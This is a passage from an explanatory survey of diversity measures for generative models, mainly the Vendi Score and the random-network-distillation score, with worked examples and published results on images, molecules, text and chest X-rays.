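Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0

Multiplying a list of numbers by a table normally changes the list's proportions, but for certain lists it only scales every number by the same factor, called an eigenvalue. The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, which rules out negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity between embeddings meets this condition. The eigenvalues of K/n also add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The name Vendi is short for von Neumann diversity, after the quantum-mechanical entropy with the same formula.

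Take two identical pictures of a terrier and two identical pictures of a boat, and let a terrier and a boat have similarity 0. The entries of K/4 are:

| | Terrier | Terrier | Boat | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the list (1, 1, 0, 0) by this table gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so 1/2 is an eigenvalue. The list (0, 0, 1, 1) also gives the eigenvalue 1/2, and the other two eigenvalues are 0. The score is exp(ln 2) = 2, so the four pictures are as varied as two completely different ones.

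If three pictures each have similarity 0.5 to the other two, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is about 2.38. It would be 3 if the pictures had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical.

In a set of 90 identical terriers and 10 identical boats, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38, the same as the species formula gives. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the two always match when items of the same kind are identical and items of different kinds have nothing in common, because the eigenvalues are then the shares of each kind. The Vendi Score therefore equals the ecologists' count where that count applies, and it can also be computed when nobody has defined any kinds.

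The Vendi Score runs from 1 to the number of items and, like other effective numbers, can be read as a count. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) contrasts this scale with that of average distance, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Comparison with average distance

Average distance becomes less informative as variety grows. In a large set split evenly between two completely different kinds of output, the average distance is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, while the Vendi Score goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

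In an earlier example, ten answers split evenly between two unrelated meanings had the same average distance as ten answers that were each 0.56 from all the others. But the Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 6 for the second.

Average similarity can also miss differences in how attributes are combined. In an example from Friedman and Dieng, two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and color, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 otherwise. A set of two red circles and two blue squares has the same average similarity as a set of a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and about 2.83 for the second, where shape does not depend on color. Friedman and Dieng also found that one molecule generator ranked among the most varied by average distance but last by the Vendi Score, because it produced many duplicates.

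Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They changed one property of the sets at a time (the number of kinds, the balance between them, or how different they were) and checked whether each measure put five sets in the right order. On artificial data, the Vendi Score's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the right order for all three properties. On sentences from Wikipedia, its correlation averaged 0.77, and the best measure, graph entropy, reached only 0.88. Average distance is the most common choice in language research, but its correlation on real text was about half what it was on artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi Score also has faults, and can rise when two items become more alike.

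### Rare kinds and large groups

The Vendi Score has a setting, the order q, that determines how much rare kinds count. Pasarkar and Dieng take it from the Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers in ecology:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), summed over the eigenvalues above 0

The ordinary Vendi Score is the limit as the order approaches 1. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) gives two other cases, the number of eigenvalues above 0 at order 0 and 1/Σ λᵢ² at order 2. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table shows how the score changes with the order for three sets of pictures.

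| Order | 90 identical terriers and 10 identical boats | Ten different pictures, after copies of one replace five others | Ten terriers, each with similarity 0.99 to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 4.16 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 3.41 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 2.50 | 1.02 |
| Infinity | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.01 |

Low orders are sensitive to rare kinds. The boats count as much as the terriers at order 0 but hardly matter at infinite order. High orders are sensitive to duplication because they depend on the largest group. The set in the middle column originally scored 10 at every order. Adding the copies reduced its score to 5 at order 0 and to about 1.7 at infinite order.

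The last column shows why very low orders are risky. At order 0, ten almost identical pictures of terriers count as ten different pictures, because any difference produces an eigenvalue above 0. Real embeddings nearly always differ slightly, so order 0 mostly counts the pictures. Pasarkar and Dieng saw this problem when they removed a rare shape, about 1% of the total, from 20,000 simulated shapes of a small molecule. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed noticeably, while those of very low or infinite order barely changed. The very low orders were insensitive to the loss because the common shapes also varied a lot.

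For image generators, they advise using an order between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to look for duplicates. The evidence for using infinite order this way is confusing. They compared 40 image generators and found that those with higher infinite-order scores made pictures that people more often mistook for real ones, and that tended to lie closer to the training data than to unseen test data. They conclude that a high score is a sign of duplicates clustered around memorized pictures. But by the formula, a large group of duplicates raises the largest eigenvalue and lowers the score, as in the table. The correlation may mean only that models that stay close to their training data also reproduce its balance, so that no one group dominates. It is weak support for their suggestion that Vendi Scores could reveal memorization when the training data are secret.

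Order 2 also has a separate name, the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, from Jalali, Li and Farnia, in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*. It needs no eigenvalues:

RKE = 1 / (average of k(x, x′)² over all n² pairs, including each item with itself)

For the two terriers and two boats, half of the 16 squared similarities are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.5 and the score, its reciprocal, is 2. For large sets, this is much faster than finding the eigenvalues of an n-by-n table, which takes time proportional to n³. The ordinary Vendi Score also has a shortcut when the similarity is a cosine between embeddings of length d, because a d-by-d table has the same nonzero eigenvalues, however many outputs there are.

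### A test with 1,000 known modes

Friedman and Dieng tested the score on images with a known number of modes. Each image contains three handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue, stacked on top of each other. Each color can be any of ten digits, so there are 1,000 possible combinations. They trained two GANs on 60,000 of these images and drew 10,000 samples from each.

The usual way to check for mode collapse is to have a classifier label the samples and count how many of the 1,000 combinations appear. Friedman and Dieng used the same classifier for their similarity function. If p(y|x) is the probability it gives to combination y for picture x, then

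k(x, x′) = Σ_y √[ p(y|x) × p(y|x′) ]

| | Combinations that appear | Effective number, from the share of each combination | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921.0 | 746.7 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 948.7 | 866.6 |
| Real data | 1,000 | 950.8 | 943.7 |

Both GANs produced all 1,000 combinations, so the usual count is the same for both and for the real data. Their Vendi Scores are 21% and 8% below the real data's. The middle column gives the results of the species formula on the classifier's labels, which show that imbalance explains only a small part of the gap.

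The rest comes from pictures that the classifier was unsure about. If it were certain of every picture, any two pictures would have a similarity of 1 or 0, and the last two columns would be the same. If instead every picture in a set were halfway between a 3 and an 8, the two digits would have equal shares and their effective number would be 2, but the Vendi Score would be 1 because the pictures are all alike. The gap between the columns is 174 for the self-conditioned GAN and 7 for the real data, so the GAN's lower score probably reflects some badly drawn digits, which is a fault of quality as well as variety.

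The Vendi Score can also rank models differently from measures that use a reference set. Friedman and Dieng compared three generators trained on photographs of cats. ADM, a diffusion model, had the highest recall (0.52) but the lowest Vendi Score (13.09). RQ-VT, which builds a picture piece by piece, had a recall of 0.48 and a Vendi Score of 14.91. Friedman and Dieng suggest that ADM may cover more of the real photographs while producing many near-duplicates. Recall would not show the duplication because it does not measure how evenly the outputs are spread.

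### Noise and other unwanted variety

The main objection to the Vendi Score is that noise can get a high score. If the similarity function assigns a similarity of zero to every pair of different frames of static, a hundred frames score 100, the highest possible for a set of that size.

Whether this happens depends on the similarity function, sometimes in arbitrary ways. For example, the similarity between two large frames of static can be measured as the cosine between their lists of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the similarity is about 0.75, and 100 frames score about 5.5. If black is −1 instead, the similarity is about 0 and the score is nearly 100, although the frames look the same as before.

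Friedman and Dieng acknowledge the objection but note that it applies equally to average distance and to counts of distinct n-grams. Their answer is to report a measure of quality as well. This fits Fowl and colleagues' separation of quality from diversity, but it doesn't meet their requirement that noise should not count as diversity, unless the similarity function rates frames of static as similar to one another.

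The reply also brings back part of the problem that a reference-free measure was meant to avoid, because precision compares outputs with real data. Someone without a reference set needs another way to judge quality, such as human ratings.

Outputs of perfect quality can still vary in unwanted ways. If a user asks for 100 terriers and the model draws 90 terriers and 10 realistic boats, the score rises from 1 to 1.38, and rating each picture for realism would not reveal the mistake. Comparing the outputs with a reference set of terriers would reveal it. Without such a set, someone has to check separately that the outputs match the request.

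### The data behind the embedding

The Vendi Score doesn't need the training data of the model under test, but its similarity function usually depends on other training data. Friedman and Dieng compared images by the cosine similarity between Inception embeddings, which reflect what Inception learned from ImageNet. Later work on images mostly uses DINOv2, which was trained on a different collection of photographs. The score is "reference-free" in that the user doesn't have to supply a reference set, but it can still carry assumptions from earlier data.

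The choice of similarity measure affects the results. For photographs of cats, the largest eigenvalues corresponded to particular breeds under Inception similarity, but to broad differences in brightness and color under raw pixel similarity. The photographs in CIFAR-10 scored 19.5 with Inception and 3.5 with pixels.

Friedman and Dieng also scored each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs. Inception scores seemed lower for categories such as castles, which have their own ImageNet class, and higher for categories such as clocks and keyboards, which are harder for the network to classify. The score therefore seems to depend partly on how closely a category matches ImageNet's labels, although castles may also be more alike than clocks.

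There is some evidence that the choice of network matters less for rankings. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used the Vendi Score to compare ways of getting a language model to produce varied ideas. Rankings from other text embeddings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the main one. However, the test covered only one language model and one set of tasks, and all five embeddings were made to compare meanings. Su and colleagues found that the choice of embedding changed how well individual measures worked, even among embeddings of meaning. An embedding of writing style could not detect variety of meaning at all.

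### Why samples must be the same size

Suppose a model produces two completely different kinds of picture, each half the time. Its true effective number is 2. A sample of one picture always scores 1. Two pictures score 1 if they match and 2 if they don't, so the average score (a geometric mean) is about 1.41. With three pictures the average is about 1.61, and it continues to rise towards 2 as the sample grows.

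*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves in general that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the sample grows. The proof starts with n + 1 outputs and removes one at random. On average, the smaller sets contain the same mix as the full set, though each is a little lopsided. A mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of its parts, so the full set's entropy is at least the average entropy of the smaller sets.

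By a classical result, the entropy of a large sample of n items from r equally common, wholly different kinds comes out too low by about (r − 1)/(2n). With 1,000 kinds and 10,000 samples, that is 0.05, which lowers the effective number from 1,000 to about 951, almost exactly the 950.8 for the real data in the middle column of the table of stacked digits. If Friedman and Dieng scored 10,000 real pictures, as they did for the GANs, the real data fell short of 1,000 because of the sample size, not because combinations were missing or rare.

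The effect can be large for photographs. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, scored growing samples of ImageNet with two similarity functions. With cosine similarity between DINOv2 embeddings, the Vendi Score had almost settled by 5,000 pictures. They also used a Gaussian similarity, which falls off with the distance between two embeddings:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² )

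With this function, the score was still rising quickly at 20,000 pictures, about the most for which the exact calculation is practical. RKE nearly settled with fewer than 10,000 pictures under both functions. Ospanov and Farnia prove that scores of order 2 or more always settle at a known rate, whatever the similarity function.

A larger sample keeps adding small eigenvalues for rare details, and these affect the Vendi Score much more at order 1 than at order 2. Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated Vendi Score that keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the others equally among them. The truncated score settles with a sample size proportional to t, but it ignores some of the rare kinds of output that might make a set varied.

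Two tables in Farnia and colleagues give different Vendi Scores for ImageNet's real photographs, 2,534 and 1,748. Both apparently use the same network and similarity function, so the sample sizes probably differ. The RKE scores in the two tables are nearly equal, at 36.8 and 36.4. A Vendi Score means little without the sample size, and a fair comparison of two models needs the same number of outputs from each.

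### Generators compared with real data

Farnia and colleagues compared well-known image generators with their training data, using equal sample sizes. They mainly used DINOv2 embeddings and the Gaussian similarity. The table shows the Vendi Scores for real images and for the most and least varied generators on three datasets.

| Dataset | Real images | Most varied generator | Least varied generator |
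|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 (ADM) | 1,655 (BigGAN) |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 (StyleGAN-XL) | 153 (Efficient VDVAE) |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 (DDPM) | 197 (StyleGAN) |

Real images scored higher than every generator on all three datasets, and RKE gave the same result. The best generator scored 10% lower than real images on ImageNet, 13% lower on bedrooms and 33% lower on faces. Farnia and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other networks and with cosine similarity, and real images always scored at least as high as generated ones. In an earlier, smaller comparison, Friedman and Dieng also found that none of their generators matched the Vendi Score of its training set.

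Farnia and colleagues also trained the same models on less data. StyleGAN-XL was trained on ImageNet, and a latent diffusion model on the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ.

| Model and training data | Vendi Score | RKE | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, all | 2,203 | 31.3 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| StyleGAN-XL, half | 1,432 | 20.8 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN-XL, a tenth | 255 | 15.0 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
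| Latent diffusion, all | 295 | 10.2 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Latent diffusion, half | 261 | 9.2 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Latent diffusion, a quarter | 170 | 7.1 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Models trained on less data were less varied by nearly every measure, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the measure. Training StyleGAN-XL on a tenth of ImageNet lowered its Vendi Score by 88% but its coverage by only 3%.

#### Does the size of the training set explain the gap?

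Farnia and colleagues propose that the shortfall begins with the training set, which is a finite sample and so contains less variety than the world it comes from. Three pictures typically score less than 2 in the example above for the same reason. A model that learns to match its training set will have the same lower variety. The experiments with smaller training sets fit this account.

The limited size of the training set probably explains only part of the gap. A program that drew 20,000 faces at random from FFHQ's 70,000, allowing repeats, would return about 17,400 different ones, so it should score nearly as well as 20,000 real faces. The best generator scored a third lower, so it lost variety that its training set contained. The RKE results support this. RKE stabilizes with fewer than 10,000 pictures, so a training set of 70,000 has nearly the same RKE as an unlimited supply, yet the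 generators' RKE scores were also lower than the real data's.

Farnia and colleagues call the size of the training set one possible cause of the shortfall. They note that models that had overfitted small training sets still didn't reproduce enough of those images to match their variety. Training on less data can also make a model worse in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the loss of variety in the data.

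The imaginary program would almost certainly outscore every face generator in the table, although it creates nothing. A reference-free score doesn't automatically give a copier a perfect score, but as long as real data are more varied than generated data, copying them is still an easy way to outscore a generator that doesn't copy.

The Vendi Score and RKE need only the outputs, so they can also guide a model while it generates. Farnia and colleagues steered the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 away from pictures too similar to others it had made. Steering by RKE raised its Vendi Score from 604 to 751, against 1,748 for real images at what appears to be the same sample size. That rise is weak evidence of greater variety, because the Vendi Score is closely related to RKE. But recall also rose from 0.11 to 0.16, coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.74, and a Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 fell from 422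 to 320. The pictures were apparently more varied by these other measures too, and no less realistic, though the model still covered only a small part of what real photographs contain.

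## Can one measure serve images, text and other kinds of data?

The Vendi Score, which turns a table of similarities into an effective number, works on anything that a similarity function can compare. Friedman and Dieng keep its formula the same and change the similarity function for each kind of data. But someone has to choose that function, and for images the usual choice relies on a network trained on a large collection of photographs. Fowl and colleagues wanted a general score that didn't depend on such a collection, so they used networks with random weights.

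### How random network distillation works

Random network distillation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Burda and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Simpler rewards for novelty can trap an agent in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new. In random network distillation, one network learns to predict the output of a second, random network for whatever the agent sees, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. The first network soon learns to predict the output for static, so the reward fades.

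Fowl and colleagues turned this into a score for a set of data:

1. Build two networks of the same design with different random weights. The first, called the target, never changes.
2. Split the data at random into a training part, usually 200 items for pictures, and a held-out part.
3. Train the second network, called the predictor, to produce the same output as the target for each item in the training part.
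4. Measure the predictor's error on the items it has seen and on those it has not.
5. Compute the score below, average it over the last ten of 50 passes through the training part, and repeat everything with new networks and new splits, usually 40 times.

If T(x) and P(x) are the outputs of the target and the predictor for item x, then

E(S) = average of ‖T(x) − P(x)‖² over the items in S

RND score = [E(unseen) − E(seen)] / [E(unseen) + E(seen)]

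If a model draws the same terrier every time, the held-out pictures match the training ones, so the two errors are equal and the score is 0. If the pictures vary a lot, learning about some of them helps less with the others, and the gap between the errors widens. If the error is 0.10 on the training pictures and 0.12 on the held-out ones, the score is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09.

The division makes the score independent of the data's scale. Doubling every number in the data can quadruple both errors, to 0.40 and 0.48 in the example. The gap then grows from 0.02 to 0.08, but the score stays at 0.09.

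### Tests on images

The main test varied BigGAN's truncation setting. Higher settings give more variety but lower quality. Fowl and colleagues scored pictures generated for ten ImageNet classes at settings of 0.02, 0.5 and 1.0, along with real photographs from the same classes. The table shows five of the ten classes.

| Class | BigGAN, 0.02 | BigGAN, 0.5 | BigGAN, 1.0 | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
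| Tench (a fish) | 0.0025 | 0.0144 | 0.0293 | 0.0358 |
| Tibetan terrier | 0.0074 | 0.0246 | 0.0257 | 0.0263 |
| Tiger beetle | 0.0045 | 0.0068 | 0.0136 | 0.0352 |
| Academic gown | 0.0032 | 0.0145 | 0.0231 | 0.0431 |
| Hook | 0.0049 | 0.0223 | 0.0271 | 0.0445 |

The score ranked the three settings correctly in all ten classes, but the differences are small. Even at the highest BigGAN score, 0.0372, the error was only about 8% larger on unseen pictures than on seen ones. With 50 runs per score, the confidence intervals for settings 0.5 and 1.0 still overlap in nine of the ten classes, so a user comparing two sets of pictures from one class could easily get the order wrong. The result across all ten classes is much stronger, since guessing would get every class right only about once in a thousand tries.

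Among the real photographs, Tibetan terriers scored lowest and hooks highest, which seems sensible because the label "hook" covers very different objects. Real photographs also outscored BigGAN's most varied pictures in all ten classes. Fowl and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is fair only if both tests used the same settings, but the result is consistent with the Vendi Scores of real and generated images.

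BigGAN and SAGAN generally produced more varied pictures than the older AC-GAN, but the score revealed one class, tench, in which SAGAN had collapsed and produced nearly uniform pictures. For faces, the newer RealnessGAN scored higher than PGAN, whose faces tend to share one pose and scale.

The comparison of SinGAN and ConSinGAN, which each learn from a single photograph, is harder to interpret. Fowl and colleagues pooled the pictures made from several photographs before splitting them, so the scores include differences between the original photographs. The comparison is fair because both models started from the same photographs, but the scores don't show how much variety either model added to its original. A model that only copied its original would score close to 0, since the predictor would already have seen all the held-out pictures.

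Fowl and colleagues also found that the score was far higher for photographs from the ImageNet class "slot" than for random colored static. Raw pixel distance fails this test. The likely reason for the score's success is that image networks average over many pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one pixel of static is typically about 0.29 from the mean, but the average of the 65,536 pixels in a 256×256 frame is typically only 0.001 from it. After averaging, all frames of static therefore give the target nearly the same input, so the predictor has little to learn.

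### Tests on text

For text, Fowl and colleagues replaced the image networks with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, replacing all but the most frequent words with a marker for unknown words.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| WikiText, 5,000 words | 1.054 |
| WikiText, 10,000 words | 1.426 |
| WikiText, 15,000 words | 1.588 |
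| WikiText, 20,000 words | 1.645 |
| WikiText, 25,000 words | 1.686 |
| Written by GPT-1 | 1.556 |
| Written by GPT-2 | 1.644 |
| WikiText, unaltered | 1.695 |

A larger vocabulary always gave a higher score. Human text scored higher than text from the early language model GPT-2, which scored higher than text from its predecessor, GPT-1.

The text evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the image tests. Although Fowl and colleagues criticize counts of distinct words, their only text experiment with a known answer treats the number of distinct words as the true diversity, so a score that only tracked vocabulary would pass it perfectly. GPT-2's score is almost identical to that of WikiText with its vocabulary cut to 20,000 words, so vocabulary could explain that result too. The comparison with human text is also uneven, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 continued prompts from book summaries while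 the human text came from Wikipedia.

Every score in the table is above 1, which is impossible under the formula because errors can't be negative. The graphs for the same experiments plot the gap between the two errors, so the published scores are probably raw gaps without the final division.

### Cost and comparability

Fowl and colleagues conclude that the score should only be used to compare sets within one setup. It changes with the design of the networks, the number of passes and the size of the training part. With very few training items, any set looks diverse because the predictor learns too little to handle unseen items, while with very many, even a varied set can get a low score because the predictor has already seen something similar to every item in it. Fowl and colleagues reran parts of the truncation test with 100 and 500 training pictures, with fewer passes and with other network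 designs. The scores changed, but the order of the three settings did not.

It is also slow. Twenty runs on one ImageNet class took about 3.85 hours on a graphics processor, so the truncation test, with 50 runs for each of 30 sets, would take about 290 hours at that rate. Ba and colleagues calculated a Vendi Score for 5,000 pictures in 1.6 seconds from a precomputed table of similarities, but the exact calculation took half an hour for 40,000.

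### Do random features capture meaning?

Random networks preserve some information about content. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports that a simple classifier given 4,096 random features identified 10.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 3.4% for a classifier given the raw pixels and 0.1% for guessing. But the fully trained classifier that Ravuri and Vinyals used as their baseline reached 73.1%, so most of what distinguishes one kind of object from another is hard to recover from random features.

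Lee, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, examined which images random networks place close together by searching real photographs for the nearest neighbors of a generated face. Of the trained networks, Inception returned adults in caps, and SwAV returned men in front of green foliage, as in the generated image. The random networks returned pictures with similar color and brightness, but of people of different ages and genders against different backgrounds.

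They then altered a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in several ways and used the formula behind FID to measure how far each altered set was from the original. The table shows three of these changes, each at its strongest. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Change | Inception, trained | SwAV, trained | Swin, random | ViT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 41.09 | 3.41 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
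| Colors and brightness altered by up to 30% | 28.16 | 7.37 | 459.22 | 229.07 |
| Three quarters of the photographs replaced with pictures from other datasets | 89.63 | 17.50 | 32.77 | 19.90 |

The trained networks responded most strongly to replacing most of the photographs, but the random networks responded less than a tenth as strongly to this as to altering the colors. They also barely responded to noise, which fits the result with static and is closer to human perception than trained Inception's strong response.

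Lee and colleagues didn't test the RND score itself, so this evidence is indirect. But the score depends on the same kind of features, so for pictures it probably reflects variety in color and brightness more than variety in content. The truncation test can't rule this out, because truncation makes pictures more alike in every way at once. Fowl and colleagues' example of widening support, from brown dogs to brown, black and white ones, is also a change of color, so ten breeds of brown dog would be a harder test.

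Random features can be good enough to rank generators. Lee and colleagues compared five pairs of image generators, and random and trained features gave the same ranking for four of them. For the fifth, both trained networks ranked the diffusion model ADM higher, while all four random ones ranked BigGAN higher. Scores from random convolutional networks, the type that Fowl and colleagues used for images, also varied widely between sets of random weights, which is a good reason to average over many runs. Lee and colleagues recommend using random and trained features together.

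Random features are most useful when no suitable trained network exists. Naeem and colleagues scored generated recordings of spoken digits from zero to nine by turning the sounds into pictures and comparing them with real recordings using an image network. The generated recordings were not very realistic but did cover many of the digits. With a network trained on ImageNet, recall was 0.029 and coverage 0.020, as if the recordings had almost no variety. With a random network, they were 0.572 and 0.653. Nobody knows the true values, but the higher ones are surely more plausible. There is a similar case for using the method to detect repetition. *Towards a Phenomenological Understanding of Neural Networks* (2023) describes building a small training set by adding items that the predictor gets badly wrong, since a large error suggests that the set contains nothing like them yet.

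*Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) offers less favorable evidence. It used network-based similarity scores to predict how alike people find simple charts and symbols. For most tasks, networks with random weights did about as well as plain pixel error.

Text poses a more basic difficulty. A random language network starts by giving each word an arbitrary list of numbers, so "film" is no closer to "movie" than to "giraffe". Measured with such a network, five comments that call a film dull in different words would probably come out as varied as five comments on different subjects. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for individual features that stand for a single concept. The search found none of 175 known concepts in untrained versions of two models and 11 in a third, but a separate open-ended search of the third turned up only one feature, which responded to unrelated words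 such as "widely" and "itched". Many features together could hold information that no single one does, but Fowl and colleagues did not test whether their text score can detect a paraphrase.

### One formula for molecules and captions

Friedman and Dieng ask the user to supply the measure of similarity. For molecules, chemists already have a standard one based on fingerprints, which list the small groups of atoms that each molecule contains. The similarity of two molecules is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups found in either. If each has 30 groups and they share 10, the similarity is 10/50, or 0.2.

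The usual measure of variety in this field is average dissimilarity, also called average distance. Friedman and Dieng compared it with the Vendi Score on 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators. Four of the generators appear below with their training data.

| Source of molecules | Average dissimilarity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.855 | 403.9 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.859 | 501.1 |
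| Hidden Markov model | 0.871 | 250.9 |
| Combinatorial generator | 0.873 | 536.9 |
| N-gram model | 0.874 | 479.8 |

The hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model, has the third-highest average dissimilarity of the eight generators but by far the lowest Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng looked at 250 of its molecules and found clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

Average dissimilarity barely falls when a model repeats molecules, because each copy matches only a few of the others. Suppose a model produces 2,500 molecules that have nothing in common. The average dissimilarity is 0.9996 and the Vendi Score is 2,500. If it instead produces 250 such molecules ten times each, a chemist who tested them all would pay for each experiment ten times. The average dissimilarity only falls to 0.996, while the Vendi Score falls to 250.

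Seven of the eight generators also have higher Vendi Scores than their training data, whereas real photographs scored higher than every image generator in the comparisons by Farnia and colleagues. The molecule generators may be combining groups of atoms in new ways or producing formally valid molecules that no chemist would want, and the score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The same formula works on text, but the choice of similarity function can make the result misleading. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions, measuring similarity by overlap in words and phrases. Sets written by five different people scored 4.88 out of 5 on average, so the captions were almost completely different by this measure, although each set described a single photograph. A function that compared meanings would probably give a much lower score.

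### How the similarity function decides the result

Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of each category of photographs in CIFAR-100 twice, once with pixel similarity and once with Inception similarity. With pixels, aquarium fish were among the most varied categories because the photographs differ in color, brightness and orientation. Cockroaches were among the least varied, since many photographs have white backgrounds. With Inception, the type of object seemed to matter more, so castles scored low and clocks scored high. Neither ranking is wrong, since a designer who wants a range of color schemes might prefer the first, while most people who ask for varied pictures probably want something closer to the second.

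The choice of similarity function can reverse a comparison between models. Among three generators of bedroom images, StyleGAN had the highest Vendi Score with Inception similarity (8.76) but the lowest with pixel similarity (3.09). With pixel similarity, the other two generators scored higher than the real photographs.

Sourget and colleagues found a similar problem, with more practical consequences, in chest X-rays. They divided the X-rays by the patient's sex and, separately, by the make of scanner, and calculated Vendi Scores with three kinds of image features.

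| Features compared | All X-rays | Women | Men | Philips scanner | Other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 2.96 | **3.09** | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.56 |
| Directions of edges | **28.49** | 27.46 | 21.94 | 23.50 | 23.29 |
| Inception | 5.24 | 5.19 | 5.07 | **6.07** | 3.96 |

Each kind of feature gives a different set the highest score. In the middle row, the full collection may lead partly because it is twice as large as the others, and Vendi Scores tend to rise with sample size. The bottom row is stranger, because X-rays from one scanner score higher than X-rays from both. A radiology resident told the researchers that the diversity of an X-ray collection depends mainly on the scanner, because different machines produce different textures. The ranking based on Inception features contradicts that view.

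It was also a poor guide to usefulness. Sourget and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained only on Philips X-rays scored 0.65, while the one trained on the full collection scored 0.80. These scores are uncertain because only 306 of the 86,460 training X-rays showed the condition. The interview covered only one resident.

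The rule for comparing data points matters even when the data and features are the same. Ba and colleagues sampled points from curved surfaces and tested how well each sample's Vendi Score predicted the surface's curvature. The average squared error was 0.229 with a similarity based on the sum of the differences in each coordinate, and 0.053 with the Gaussian similarity.

PLDiv, a different general measure, starts with every item in its own cluster, merges clusters as the allowed distance grows, and gives a higher score when clusters stay separate for longer. When classes of colored digits were added one at a time, PLDiv rose almost in proportion, while the Vendi Score tended to fall. This comparison favors PLDiv because each new class also made the set bigger, and PLDiv can rise with sample size. On ImageNet photographs, it rose from 47 to 233 when the sample grew from 5,000 to 40,000. PLDiv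 also requires a chosen distance between items, usually from an embedding.

Results can be stable when the similarity functions are all meant to capture the same thing. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) tested the DCScore measure with four text embeddings, and the scores' correlation with the expected diversity was above 0.96 for all four. But an embedding built for one purpose may not suit another. Su and colleagues based their main conclusions on a small model, MiniLM, because two larger ones were optimized for search rather than for distances that reflect meaning.

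### What generality means

A measure can be general because its formula works on any data, or because its scores mean the same thing on any data. The Vendi Score and the RND score are general only in the first sense. Fowl and colleagues warn users about this limit. It is easier to forget with the Vendi Score, which looks like a count. A score of 4.88 for captions counts sets of words, while a score of 250.9 for molecules counts combinations of atom groups, so the two scores don't show that the molecules are fifty times as varied as the captions.

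The RND score has no explicit similarity function, but the design of its random network determines which outputs it treats as similar. A network that averages over neighboring pixels treats all static as similar, and one that represents each word separately treats synonyms as different. The user chooses the design but can't say in advance what it will count as similar. An explicit similarity function lets other people inspect the choice and object to it.

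Some fields can supply a similarity function more easily than others, and a field may need several. Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of groups of perfume molecules, first by chemical structure and then by the words people use to describe their smell. The two scores were correlated, and groups labeled "waxy" or "fatty" had little variety by either. Still, a chemist looking for new structures and a perfumer looking for new scents would want different functions.

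Trying several similarity functions is an easy way to find out whether a conclusion depends on the choice of function. In a collection of celebrity photographs, nearly all the functions that Friedman and Dieng tried showed more variety among the men than among the women, so that finding is fairly safe. For Amazon reviews, the result depended on the function. Five-star reviews were the most varied of all the star ratings when similarity was measured by shared phrases, but the least varied when it was measured by an embedding of meaning, perhaps because they express the same enthusiasm in many different words.

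## Do diversity measures obey the rules one would expect of them?

Common formulas for turning the distances between outputs into a diversity score sometimes give the less varied set the higher score, even when everyone agrees on the distances. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025) collected such cases in *Measuring Diversity* and proposed three rules, or axioms, that a measure should obey. The rules compare sets with the same number of items, and a distance of 0 means that two items are duplicates.

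1. Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrinks, the score must rise.
2. Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item that has no copy in the set must raise the score.
3. Continuity: the score must not jump when the distances change by a tiny amount.

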